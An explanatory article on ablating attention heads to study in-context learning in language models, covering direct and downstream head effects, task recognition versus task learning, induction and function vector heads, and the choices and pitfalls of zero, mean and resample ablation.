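# Component-specific ablation of attention heads in in-context learning

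## In-context learning and the ways an attention head can affect a prediction

Component-specific ablation is a family of experiments in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers ablate, or disable, part of a network, usually by overwriting its output, and observe the effect on its predictions. Here they ablate attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones, to study in-context learning. In in-context learning, a language model performs a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Even a modest model has many heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ranked the heads of twelve models, including Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024.

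In this literature, "component" can mean a part of what a single head does, such as its direct effect on the output. It can also mean a part of in-context learning, either task recognition (finding the set of possible answers) or task learning (favouring the right answer within that set). A component-specific ablation may isolate either kind of component.

### A prompt with three solved examples

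Suppose a model receives these four lines:

> Review: The plot dragged and the jokes fell flat. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I walked out after an hour. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:

The solved lines are demonstrations, and the unsolved last line is the query. A capable model continues with "positive", although the prompt contains no instruction to classify anything. Some of that ability surely comes from training, since "positive" already goes with praise in ordinary English. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) also used invented labels to remove this help. For example, "foo" might follow pleasant sentences and "bar" unpleasant ones, a pairing that a model can only get from the prompt.

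*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition of in-context learning that doesn't require demonstrations. It measures how much a model's prediction error falls between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt, like the work on task recognition and task learning, use the narrower meaning, which is learning from demonstrations. The heads that matter under one measure can differ from those that matter under the other.

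### From the prompt to a score for each word

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which then passes through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes one token's vector at a time. Every head and every MLP reads the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this structure and compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only through it.

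Consider one head at the final colon, where the model has to produce its answer. The head multiplies the colon's vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector, and multiplies the vector of every token up to that point by another matrix, $W_K$, to get key vectors. (The query vector is not the query in the prompt. The field uses the same word for both.) The better a key matches the query vector, the more weight its token gets:

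$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at the colon, $x_j$ the vector at some token $j$, and $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These attention weights fix where the head looks. Two further matrices fix what it copies: $W_V$ turns each token's vector into a value vector, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The head's output at the colon is

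$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of the colon's final vector with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector. The result is that token's logit, its score as the next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change any probability. If the logit for "positive" is 2 higher than the logit for "negative", the model gives "positive" about seven times the probability of "negative". Researchers state these differences in nats, the units of the natural logarithm.

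Since every part of the model adds to the stream, the final vector at the colon is a plain sum, and so is each logit:

$$h_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{\text{heads}} a + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w\cdot e + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_w\cdot a + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} u_w\cdot m$$

where $e$ is the colon's embedding and $u_w$ the unembedding vector of token $w$. The term $u_w\cdot a$ is one head's own contribution to the logit, and computing it goes by the name of direct logit attribution. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, extend it to a pair of tokens by subtraction: if $u_{\text{positive}}\cdot a - u_{\text{negative}}\cdot a$ is above zero, the head directly favours "positive".

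Models normalise the final vector before they compute logits, and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the components' contributions do not strictly add. The usual remedy, which *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) adopts, is to hold the factor at its value from the actual run. The sum of the contributions can then be quite close to the actual logit. Gao and Gao's head and MLP contributions summed to within 0.05 nats of the answer's logit on each prompt.

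### The routes from a head to the answer

The sum gives each head's contribution in a completed run. It doesn't give the full effect of removing a head, because removing one would also change the later terms. A head can therefore affect the answer both through its own term and through the later terms it influences.

The shortest path from a head to the prediction is the direct one. The head's output at the final colon stays in the residual stream, and its inner products with the unembedding vectors are added directly to the logits. This effect may be small for any one head. Gao and Gao found no head that directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a lead of 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads.

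The rest of a head's effect is downstream, and part of it comes from changing where later heads attend. A later head computes its query and key vectors from a residual stream that already contains the earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition when the output changes the query vector and K-composition when it changes the keys. Gao and Gao's circuit depends on K-composition. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each demonstration sentence into the label token after it, and later heads use that class to find the labels that fit the query sentence. When Gao and Gao swapped one demonstration's sentence for a sentence of the other class, the right answer's lead fell by 2.87 nats. Transferring only the altered keys at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context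 in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating a single earlier head substantially reduced a later head's attention to the tokens that would have continued the pattern correctly.

The output these middle-layer heads write at a label token has no direct effect on the answer, because the model computes the answer's logits from the final colon's vector. Information stored at an earlier token can affect the answer only if a later head moves it to the final colon.

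A head can also change the vectors that later components process without changing later attention patterns. If it alters the vector at a token that a later head attends to, the later head copies something different (V-composition). If it alters a vector that an MLP reads, the MLP computes something different. Elhage and colleagues found little V-composition in the two-layer model they analyzed, though they suspected that larger models use it more. Their toy models had no MLPs, so their work doesn't show how heads affect predictions through MLPs. These effects are hard to trace because an MLP is nonlinear. A head's output may have a tiny inner product with every label's unembedding vector and still cause an MLP to raise one label's logit substantially.

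### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head's own output depends on both its attention weights and the vectors it copies, so neither alone determines it. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the first token of the prompt and 5% on the label "positive". If the vector copied from the first token would add 0.1 to the logit of "positive" at full weight, it contributes 0.06. If the vector copied from the label would add 4 at full weight, it contributes 0.2. The label therefore contributes more than three times as much as the first token, with a twelfth of the attention.

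Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, applied this decomposition to heads in three models from Pythia, a family of open research models, and found the same mismatch. One group of heads attended less to the demonstration labels than another group did, and more to the punctuation between items. Yet in 20 of 27 cases, the content of the demonstrations and the query dominated what these heads contributed. These heads, which Wang calls cancellers, also worked against the correct label, so a head that responds strongly to the demonstrations may push the model away from the correct answer.

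### Raising every label or favouring one

We can also classify a head's effects by how they change the labels' logits. Imagine a vocabulary with only three tokens, "positive", "negative" and "the", and two heads that write directly to the logits. Before either head writes to them, the logits are 1, 1 and 3. Head A adds 3 to both labels. Head B adds 1 to "positive" and subtracts 1 from "negative". The percentages below are rounded.

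| Heads present | Logits (positive, negative, the) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1, 1, 3 | 11%, 11%, 79% |
| A only | 4, 4, 3 | 42%, 42%, 16% |
| B only | 2, 0, 3 | 26%, 4%, 71% |
| A and B | 5, 3, 3 | 79%, 11%, 11% |

Head A illustrates task recognition: on its own, it limits the model to the right set of answers but gives it no preference among them. Head B illustrates task learning, because with it alone the model prefers the right label to the wrong one but still answers "the". Real heads mix the two effects, so a single logit is a poor guide to what a head does. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) point out that a head that raises the correct label's logit may also raise those of the incorrect labels, and such a head has not identified the answer.

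### Induction heads and function vector heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends to "sat" and raises the logit of "sat". Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time, and its output must increase that token's logit. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the previous token to each token's representation, so that the key for "sat" records that it follows "cat". In the film prompt, as Yang and colleagues describe for a prompt of the same form, an induction head at the last colon attends to the labels that followed the earlier colons. If it copied all three equally, it would raise the logit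 of "negative" twice as much as that of "positive", and so favour the wrong label for this query.

A function vector head carries a representation of the demonstrated task that also works in other prompts. In an example from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), adding a vector from a prompt such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" to the stream in a prompt that contains only "good:" makes the model answer "bad". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found these heads by scrambling the labels in a prompt, replacing one head's output with its average from intact prompts of the same task, and measuring how far the correct answer's probability recovered. They then summed the average outputs of the ten best heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Adding this sum to prompts with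 no demonstrations raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector lost most of its effect when they added it in the late layers, which suggests that later layers have to act on it and that it does not simply add the answer to the logits.

### What a single drop in accuracy leaves open

Suppose a researcher overwrites one head's output throughout the film prompt, repeats this over many reviews, and finds that accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. The head may have contributed directly to the logits for "positive" and "negative". It may have stored each review's class at its label token, where later heads use it to select which labels to fetch. Or it may have supplied an MLP with a description of the task. Any of these roles, or a combination, could account for the 30-point drop, because the intervention removes the head's output from every place that would have used it. Ferrando and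 colleagues call this the total effect because it includes any changes that follow when the rest of the network recomputes.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model has lost the set of possible labels or the ability to choose between them. In the three-token example, removing head A makes the model output "the", while removing head B leaves it equally likely to output either label. Both reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of ablation in general, that it measures how much performance depends on a head but doesn't explain how. A small drop in accuracy is no safer to interpret, because a head may improve predictions in one way and worsen them in another.

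## Measuring task recognition and task learning separately

Researchers first tried to separate finding the possible answers from choosing among them in experiments that altered the prompt and left the network intact. Later studies of attention heads borrowed the terms "task recognition" and "task learning" from this work but drew the boundary between them differently, so results from the two kinds of study are easy to confuse.

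### Prompts with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether demonstrations need correct labels. They gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, prompts with 16 demonstrations. They used correct labels in one condition and drew every label at random from the task's label set in the other, so "I walked out after an hour" might be labeled "positive".

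Random labels lowered performance only slightly. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, nearly every model lost between 0 and 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Some individual losses were much larger, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial sentiment. Models that predicted the label from the text scored 5 to 16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the right set. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format, while the link between a text and its label comes from pretraining. They suggested that the models were not learning new tasks, if learning means picking up that link from the demonstrations.

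Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the comparison on newer models and reached a different conclusion. Besides accuracy, they measured the log likelihood of the correct label at every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. Llama 2 70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, its average log likelihood fell by 0.51, which typically cuts the probability of the correct label to about 60% of its former value. Such a drop can leave accuracy unchanged, because a model whose probability for "positive" falls from 95% to 57% still answers "positive".

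Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier experiments found so little harm from random labels. Those experiments used no probabilistic measure and a fixed 16 demonstrations, although the harm grows as random labels accumulate. Only one of the models had more than 20 billion parameters, and on some tasks the models may have been near chance even with correct labels. Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training: identifying which of two people wrote a private message. Llama 2 models beat chance on it, so they must have learned something from the demonstrations.

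### Abstract and flipped labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that both accounts were partly right and gave the two abilities their names. They compared three conditions on 16 classification datasets:

- **Gold:** a natural template with correct labels.
- **Random:** the same template with labels drawn at random from the label set.
- **Abstract:** a bare template with digits, letters or symbols as labels, correctly paired with the texts. Because "0" already leans towards "negative" in a pretrained model, they drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt.

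The models came from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models got larger and were given more demonstrations. Even so, with eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT model by about 5. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steeply with more demonstrations. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with correct natural labels. LLaMA 65B also improved but remained further behind.

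Pan and colleagues took the random condition to measure recognition alone and the abstract condition to measure learning, but the two conditions separate these abilities imperfectly. In a two-label task, about half the random labels are wrong, so the prompt contains misleading pairs as well as uninformative ones. A large model that learns from pairs may therefore do worse than it would by recognition alone. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might solve the abstract condition by matching the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept from pretraining, which one could call an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, kept this broad division and found that the two abilities compete during pretraining.

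Demonstrations with flipped labels contradict what the model learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on six two-label tasks in which a growing share of the demonstration labels were flipped. The evaluation labels stayed the same, so a model that follows the flipped labels should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. If it had reversed every prediction, it would have scored 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their predictions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version never fell clearly below chance.

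These models are all old now. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) ran a similar test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, and 93.7% and 48.4% on IMDB, which has longer film reviews. The flipped demonstrations lowered accuracy only to about chance. It's hard to say how much of the difference from text-davinci-002 comes from size, because the prompts also differed. Wei and colleagues used 16 demonstrations per class, four times as many in total, and Krishna Kumar's prompts opened with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicted the flipped examples.

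### Two definitions of task recognition

For Pan and colleagues, a model relies on recognition alone if its prediction depends on which texts and which labels appear in the demonstrations, but not on how they are paired:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i,y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here $x_{\text{test}}$ is the query, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the text and label of demonstration $i$. Once the model recognises the task, it applies what it learned in pretraining, which can produce the right answer. Task learning means acquiring a new mapping from texts to labels from the demonstration pairs.

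Yang and colleagues present their division as that of Pan and colleagues, but they define task recognition more narrowly. In their version, task recognition identifies the set of candidate labels, and task learning finds the correct label within it. They also define the two by their effects on logits, with recognition widening the gap between the labels and all other tokens, and learning widening the gap between the correct label and the incorrect ones. Neither gap depends on where the model's knowledge came from.

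To see the difference, suppose we scramble the labels in the film prompt so that the warm, funny film is "negative", the one with the dragging plot is "positive", and the walk-out is still "negative". The query is still "I would happily watch it again", and the model answers "positive". It can't have learned this from the demonstrations, because the only favourable review among them is labelled "negative". Pan and colleagues would count the correct answer as recognition. Yang and colleagues would use recognition to explain only why the model answers with one of the two sentiment labels, and would count the choice of "positive" as learning.

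Recognition in the narrower sense cannot by itself beat guessing among the labels. Pan and colleagues attribute the smallest GPT-3 model's 10-point lead with random labels to recognition, but some of that lead must come from learning as Yang and colleagues define it. The finding that recognition barely improves with scale also does not apply to the narrower sense, because it concerns accuracy, not how often models stay within the label set.

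An earlier experiment, in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to the narrower division. It compared the answers of four instruction-tuned models with and without five demonstrations. Long and colleagues attributed most of the gain in accuracy to answers that moved into the accepted label set or format, and a smaller part to better choices among answers that were acceptable in both runs. The demonstrations spoiled about as many of these answers as they corrected. When the demonstrations had incorrect labels, the models chose worse but kept to the label set and format as well as before. This is good evidence that a prompt can worsen the choice of label without impairing recognition of the label set, but it doesn't show that different parts of the network do the two jobs.

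*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) uses "recognition" in another sense. It tests whether a label makes a model produce a name for the task, for example whether "Berlin" as the label for "Germany" triggers the token "capital". By this test, models recognise the task on some classification datasets but not on others. A model could fail this test and still answer every query with a valid label.

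### The task recognition ratio

Yang and colleagues measure recognition in the narrower sense with the task recognition ratio (TR ratio), the share of predictions that fall inside the label set, whether right or wrong. If a model answers $m$ prompts and $N_{\text{in}}$ of its answers belong to the label set $\mathbb{Y}$, its TR ratio is $N_{\text{in}}/m$. Accuracy cannot exceed the TR ratio, because every correct answer is in the label set.

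This holds only if $\mathbb{Y}$ contains every label of the task. If we built the set for each prompt from only the labels in its demonstrations, it could omit the correct answer. That would happen often in TREC, a question-classification dataset with six labels. If the labels were equally common, eight random demonstrations would include all six only about 11% of the time.

We can go one step further than Yang and colleagues and split accuracy into two factors. If $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of correct answers, then

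$$\underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{m}}_{\text{accuracy}} = \underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{in}}}{m}}_{\text{TR ratio}}\times\underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{in}}}}_{\text{accuracy among in-set answers}}$$

The second factor is an addition here and not part of their method. It has no value when no answer is in the set. Consider an invented experiment with 100 prompts, two equally common labels and three versions of a model:

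| Model | In-set answers | Correct answers | TR ratio | Accuracy among in-set answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 98 | 90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| recognition damaged | 20 | 17 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| learning damaged | 90 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The second model is the worst of the three by accuracy alone, but it's usually right when it answers with a label. The third model nearly always gives a label but does no better than a coin toss. Guessing at random among the labels gives an average accuracy of $1/|\mathbb{Y}|$, so the baseline is lower when there are more labels. Over the seven datasets that Yang and colleagues used, which have two, three or six labels each, the baseline averages about 40%.

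The fall from 0.92 to 0.85 is not evidence that the second model has also lost some of its ability to choose. The 0.85 is based on 20 answers, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points. Those answers are also a selected group, because they come only from reviews on which the model kept to the label set. These reviews may be unusually easy, which would inflate the score, or unusually hard, which would lower it. It would be fairer to compare both models on the same 20 prompts. If the intact model got 19 right, the damaged model's 17 would be a drop of two answers.

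A second factor of 0.50 also has more than one explanation. On balanced data, a model gets 0.50 if it guesses at random or if it always answers "negative". Counting how often the model predicts each label distinguishes these cases. A value well below chance, such as the 22.5% on two-label tasks with the flipped labels of Wei and colleagues, shows that the model still tells the classes apart but attaches the wrong labels to them.

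One should also compute the factors for each dataset before averaging, because the product of the mean factors can differ from the mean accuracy. Suppose the TR ratio is 1.0 on one dataset and 0.2 on another of equal size, with in-set accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9. The mean accuracy is 0.34, but the product of the mean factors is 0.42.

### Deciding whether an answer is in the label set

The TR ratio is simple to compute when each label is one token, as in the usual datasets. Pan and colleagues designed all their prompts this way so that they could read the answer off a single prediction. With longer labels, the first token may not identify the answer. If the labels are "very positive" and "very negative", a first token of "very" shows that the answer is probably in the set, but not which label it is. Choosing by the first token can also give the wrong label. Suppose a model gives "favourable"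 a probability of 0.20 and the fragment "un" 0.30, and after "un" it continues with "favourable" half the time. The first token would select "unfavourable", although the whole word has a probability of only 0.15. It is safer to score complete labels, or to let the model finish its answer and compare the text. Scoring complete labels favours short ones, however, because each additional token multiplies the score by a probability below one.

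The strict TR ratio also counts synonyms as failures of recognition. If the model answers the film query with "good", the answer is marked as a failure even though the model has clearly recognized the task. Long and colleagues handled this with three categories: answers outside the label set, answers that mean one of the labels but use unexpected wording, and answers in the expected wording. "Good" belongs in the second category, while "neutral" belongs in the first if the task has only positive and negative labels. Reporting a lenient count, which accepts synonyms, alongside the strict one would show how much of a fall in the TR ratio is only a change of wording.

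To study synonyms, Yang and colleagues projected the unembedding vector of each of 18 sentiment words onto the space spanned by the other 17. These projections were much longer than projections onto the space spanned by the vectors of 17 random tokens, so related labels do share directions. But a task with two labels spans only two dimensions, and the test doesn't show that "good" lies close to the plane of "positive" and "negative". Even if it did, the TR ratio counts predicted tokens, so a prediction of "good" still wouldn't count as one of the task's labels.

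Many experiments avoid these decisions by comparing only the scores of the allowed labels and taking the highest. Min and colleagues scored their models this way. The TR ratio is then 100% by construction, so this method cannot detect a failure of recognition. In the three-token example, "the" has a probability of 71%, "positive" 26% and "negative" 4%. The model would answer "the" if unrestricted, but restricted scoring counts "positive" as its answer. In the invented experiment, suppose the model with damaged recognition still ranks the correct label above the other one on 68 of the 80 prompts where it answered with something other than a label. Restricted scoring gives it an accuracy of 85%, compared with 17% when it can answer freely.

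Dropping unusable answers hides the same failures. Krishna Kumar excluded answers that matched no label. Without demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave such answers to 12.2% of the IMDB reviews, so its 92.4% accuracy covers only the rest. It classified about 81% of all the reviews correctly. Restricted scoring is still useful because it records a choice between the labels on every prompt, which avoids the selected group of 20. It is probably best to report it alongside the TR ratio and ordinary accuracy.

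Open-ended answers can't be checked against a list of labels. For a task in which the model writes a film review with a given sentiment, Yang and colleagues scored heads using "positive" and "negative" as a stand-in label set. They then had another language model give each finished review a single rating from 0 to 10, based on both its sentiment and whether it was a coherent review. This again mixes task learning with task recognition. A fluent review with the wrong sentiment and a text with the right sentiment that isn't a review could both get a middling rating, although the first suggests that the model failed to apply the mapping and the second that it failed to recognise the task. Rating the kind of text and its sentiment separately would come closer to measuring the two abilities, but would depend on the rater's judgement, unlike an exact match to a label.

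## Removing a whole head, and what the result can show

In the simplest experiment on attention heads, researchers overwrite a head's entire output and compare the model's answers before and after. They usually do this to a group of heads at once. They rank the heads, choose a set, decide what to replace their outputs with and at which tokens, run the model, and repeat the run with randomly chosen heads. These choices matter, because two studies that made them differently disagree about whether in-context learning depends on induction heads.

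### Scoring the heads

Studies of induction heads rank them by a prefix-matching score, also known as an induction score. The model reads a sequence of $N$ random tokens twice in a row, and the score is the average attention that the head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first copy. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it as

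$$S_{\text{PM}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}\alpha_{i,\;i-N+1}$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The token at position $i$ first appeared at $i-N$, so position $i-N+1$ holds the token that followed it. A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention there. The tokens are random, so ordinary associations between words can't explain a high score. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, repeated a 50-token sequence four times and found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98.

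The score measures only where a head attends, not what it copies, and Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they use it as a proxy. A high score also does not show that the model depends on the head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated sequences to the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This raised the models' induction scores but did not consistently improve their in-context learning. When Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop in performance.

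The function vector score comes from the intervention by which Todd and colleagues found function vector heads. It is the average rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$ when $\bar a_h^t$, head $h$'s average output on intact prompts for task $t$, replaces its output at the last token of a prompt $\tilde p$ with shuffled labels:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\tilde p}\Big[P_{h\leftarrow\bar a_h^t}(y\mid\tilde p)-P(y\mid\tilde p)\Big]$$

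Here $P(y\mid\tilde p)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, the subscript $h\leftarrow\bar a_h^t$ marks the run with the replacement, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and tasks. If the replacement raises the correct answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.26 on one prompt, that prompt contributes 0.06.

The function vector score measures how much a head helps with demonstrated tasks, while the prefix-matching score comes from attention on meaningless text. We should therefore expect performance on demonstrated tasks to fall more when heads with high function vector scores are removed than when heads with high prefix-matching scores are. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and tested the effect of removing them on 19 others. This guards against choosing heads that help only with particular tasks, but the ranking still favours heads that help with demonstrated tasks in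 general.

Removing a head with a high function vector score also may not reduce performance much. A high score shows that the head's output can help when the demonstrations are uninformative, whereas removal tests whether performance depends on that output when the demonstrations are good and every other head is working.

### Choosing how many heads to remove

Yin and Steinhardt treat the top 2% of heads by each score as the representative set, and remove between 1% and 20%, or about 10 to 205 heads in Llama 2 7B. Removing heads one at a time may miss two heads that serve the same function, since the model can lose either one without harm. Removing them together shows that the model depends on them, but not how much each contributed. A larger set is also more likely to include heads with other functions, such as keeping the text grammatical.

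### Zero, mean or another prompt's output

Once we have a set of heads, we need something to put in place of their outputs. The main options are:

- **Zero ablation** sets the head's output to a vector of zeros.
- **Mean ablation** uses the head's average output over a collection of texts.
- **Resample ablation** uses the output that the same head produced on another prompt.

A hypothetical head in the film task illustrates what each option removes. It raises the logits of both sentiment labels, but raises the correct one more. On a favourable query, it adds 4 to the logit of "positive" and 2 to that of "negative"; on an unfavourable one, these amounts are reversed. The table shows what each replacement would add directly to the two logits on a favourable query.

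| Head's output | "positive" | "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| intact | 4 | 2 |
| zero | 0 | 0 |
| mean over film prompts, half of them favourable | 3 | 3 |
| mean over many unrelated tasks | about 0 | about 0 |
| output from a film prompt with an unfavourable query | 2 | 4 |

Zero ablation removes the support for both labels and the preference between them, so it removes the head's contribution to task recognition as well as to task learning (both in the narrower sense of Yang and colleagues). A mean over film prompts removes only the preference. The head goes on raising both labels as before, so an experimenter who used this mean could wrongly conclude that it plays no part in recognition. Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which are sums of such task averages, show how much an average can retain. A mean over unrelated tasks removes both effects in this example, but it would keep anything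 the head writes on every few-shot prompt, such as a signal that an answer comes next. (A few-shot prompt is one with a few demonstrations.)

Resampling has the advantage of using an output the head really produces, but that output can add misleading information. If the source prompt is unfavourable, the head in the table pushes towards the wrong label, and accuracy may fall further than it would if the head were missing. Nothing changes when the source is favourable. Averaging over many sources gives a fairer estimate of the head's effect, and a source from another task would also remove the support for the labels.

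Zero ablation has a different problem. Later layers may never have received a zero from that head during training, so part of the damage could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information. For this reason, Yin and Steinhardt mainly used mean ablation, averaging over their task prompts. They also tried zero ablation and what they call random ablation, which takes the substitute from a different head rather than a different prompt. Their main findings held under both.

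### Choosing the tokens

We also have to choose the tokens at which to replace a head's output. If we overwrite it only at the final colon of the film prompt, we remove what the head writes there but leave what it wrote at the earlier labels. The heads that Gao and Gao traced, which copy each sentence's class into the label token after it, would then appear to have almost no effect. Overwriting their output at every token would capture this contribution, but the measured effect would also include everything else they do.

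Even experiments in the same paper can replace heads at different tokens. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) measured performance on tasks with demonstrations by replacing heads at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model then generated, using a mean from task prompts. When they measured prediction error on ordinary text, they replaced heads at every token, using a mean from natural text. A head that works mainly inside the demonstrations could therefore affect the second measure but hardly affect the first.

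### Cutting before the output matrix

Ablation code often overwrites a slice of the attention block's final output, which doesn't remove a head. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_O$, which gives another vector of 768 numbers for the residual stream. Each number in this final output is a weighted sum over all 12 heads, so numbers 65 to 128 don't belong to the second head, though they're easy to mistake for it because the two vectors have the same length.

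A block with two heads and one number per head shows the difference. Suppose the heads produce 2 and 3:

$$W_O z=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first head contributes $(2, 2)$ and the second $(3, -3)$. To remove the first head, we set the 2 to zero before the multiplication, which leaves $(3, -3)$. Setting the first number of the final output to zero instead leaves $(0, -1)$, because it removes the first number of both heads' contributions and keeps the second.

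Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. In the copying test, the prompt was four common words followed by the first three again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn, once before the output matrix and once, incorrectly, after it. The effects of the two versions correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

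The error is easy to miss because the faulty version still changes the model's predictions and produces a ranking. Huang's code checks that, just before the output matrix, the chosen head's values are zero and all the others are unchanged, and that the model's original output returns when the intervention is switched off. The same rule about where to intervene applies to mean ablation. Kapl and colleagues, for example, both record the averages and insert them immediately before the output matrix.

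### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can also hide the effect of a correct ablation. Huang used addition problems as a comparison task, but GPT-2 small got none of the 200 right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, so its accuracy could fall, but a model this accurate can lose a lot of confidence before its answers change.

Huang therefore used the log probability of the correct answer. It averaged −0.83 nats on the copying task, a typical probability of about 44%, even though nearly every answer was right. On addition it averaged −7.44 nats, a typical probability below 0.1%, and could still fall.

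In a classification task that allows only the given labels, the practical floor for accuracy is chance. Crosbie and Shutova asked Llama-3-8B whether four-letter strings followed a repeating pattern. With five demonstrations, the intact model scored 67.3%, only 17.3 points above chance. Removing the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy to 50.0%. The effect of these heads may have been larger than 17.3 points, but the task could not measure a larger drop because accuracy had already reached chance. With ten demonstrations, the model started at 91.3% and lost 39.8 points. These two drops alone don't show that the heads become more than twice as important when the prompt is longer.

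### Comparing with random heads

Removing almost any part of a network may do some harm, so researchers also remove heads at random for comparison. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the copying examples and measured them on the other half. This matters because the top heads in any ranking owe part of their position to luck. On the second half, zeroing one of the five lowered the correct answer's log probability by 0.412 nats on average. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five. The average effect was 0.029 nats for the first group and 0.051 for the second, and no random set had as large an average effect as the chosen five. All these figures come from removing one head at a time, so they don't show what happens when five heads are missing at once.

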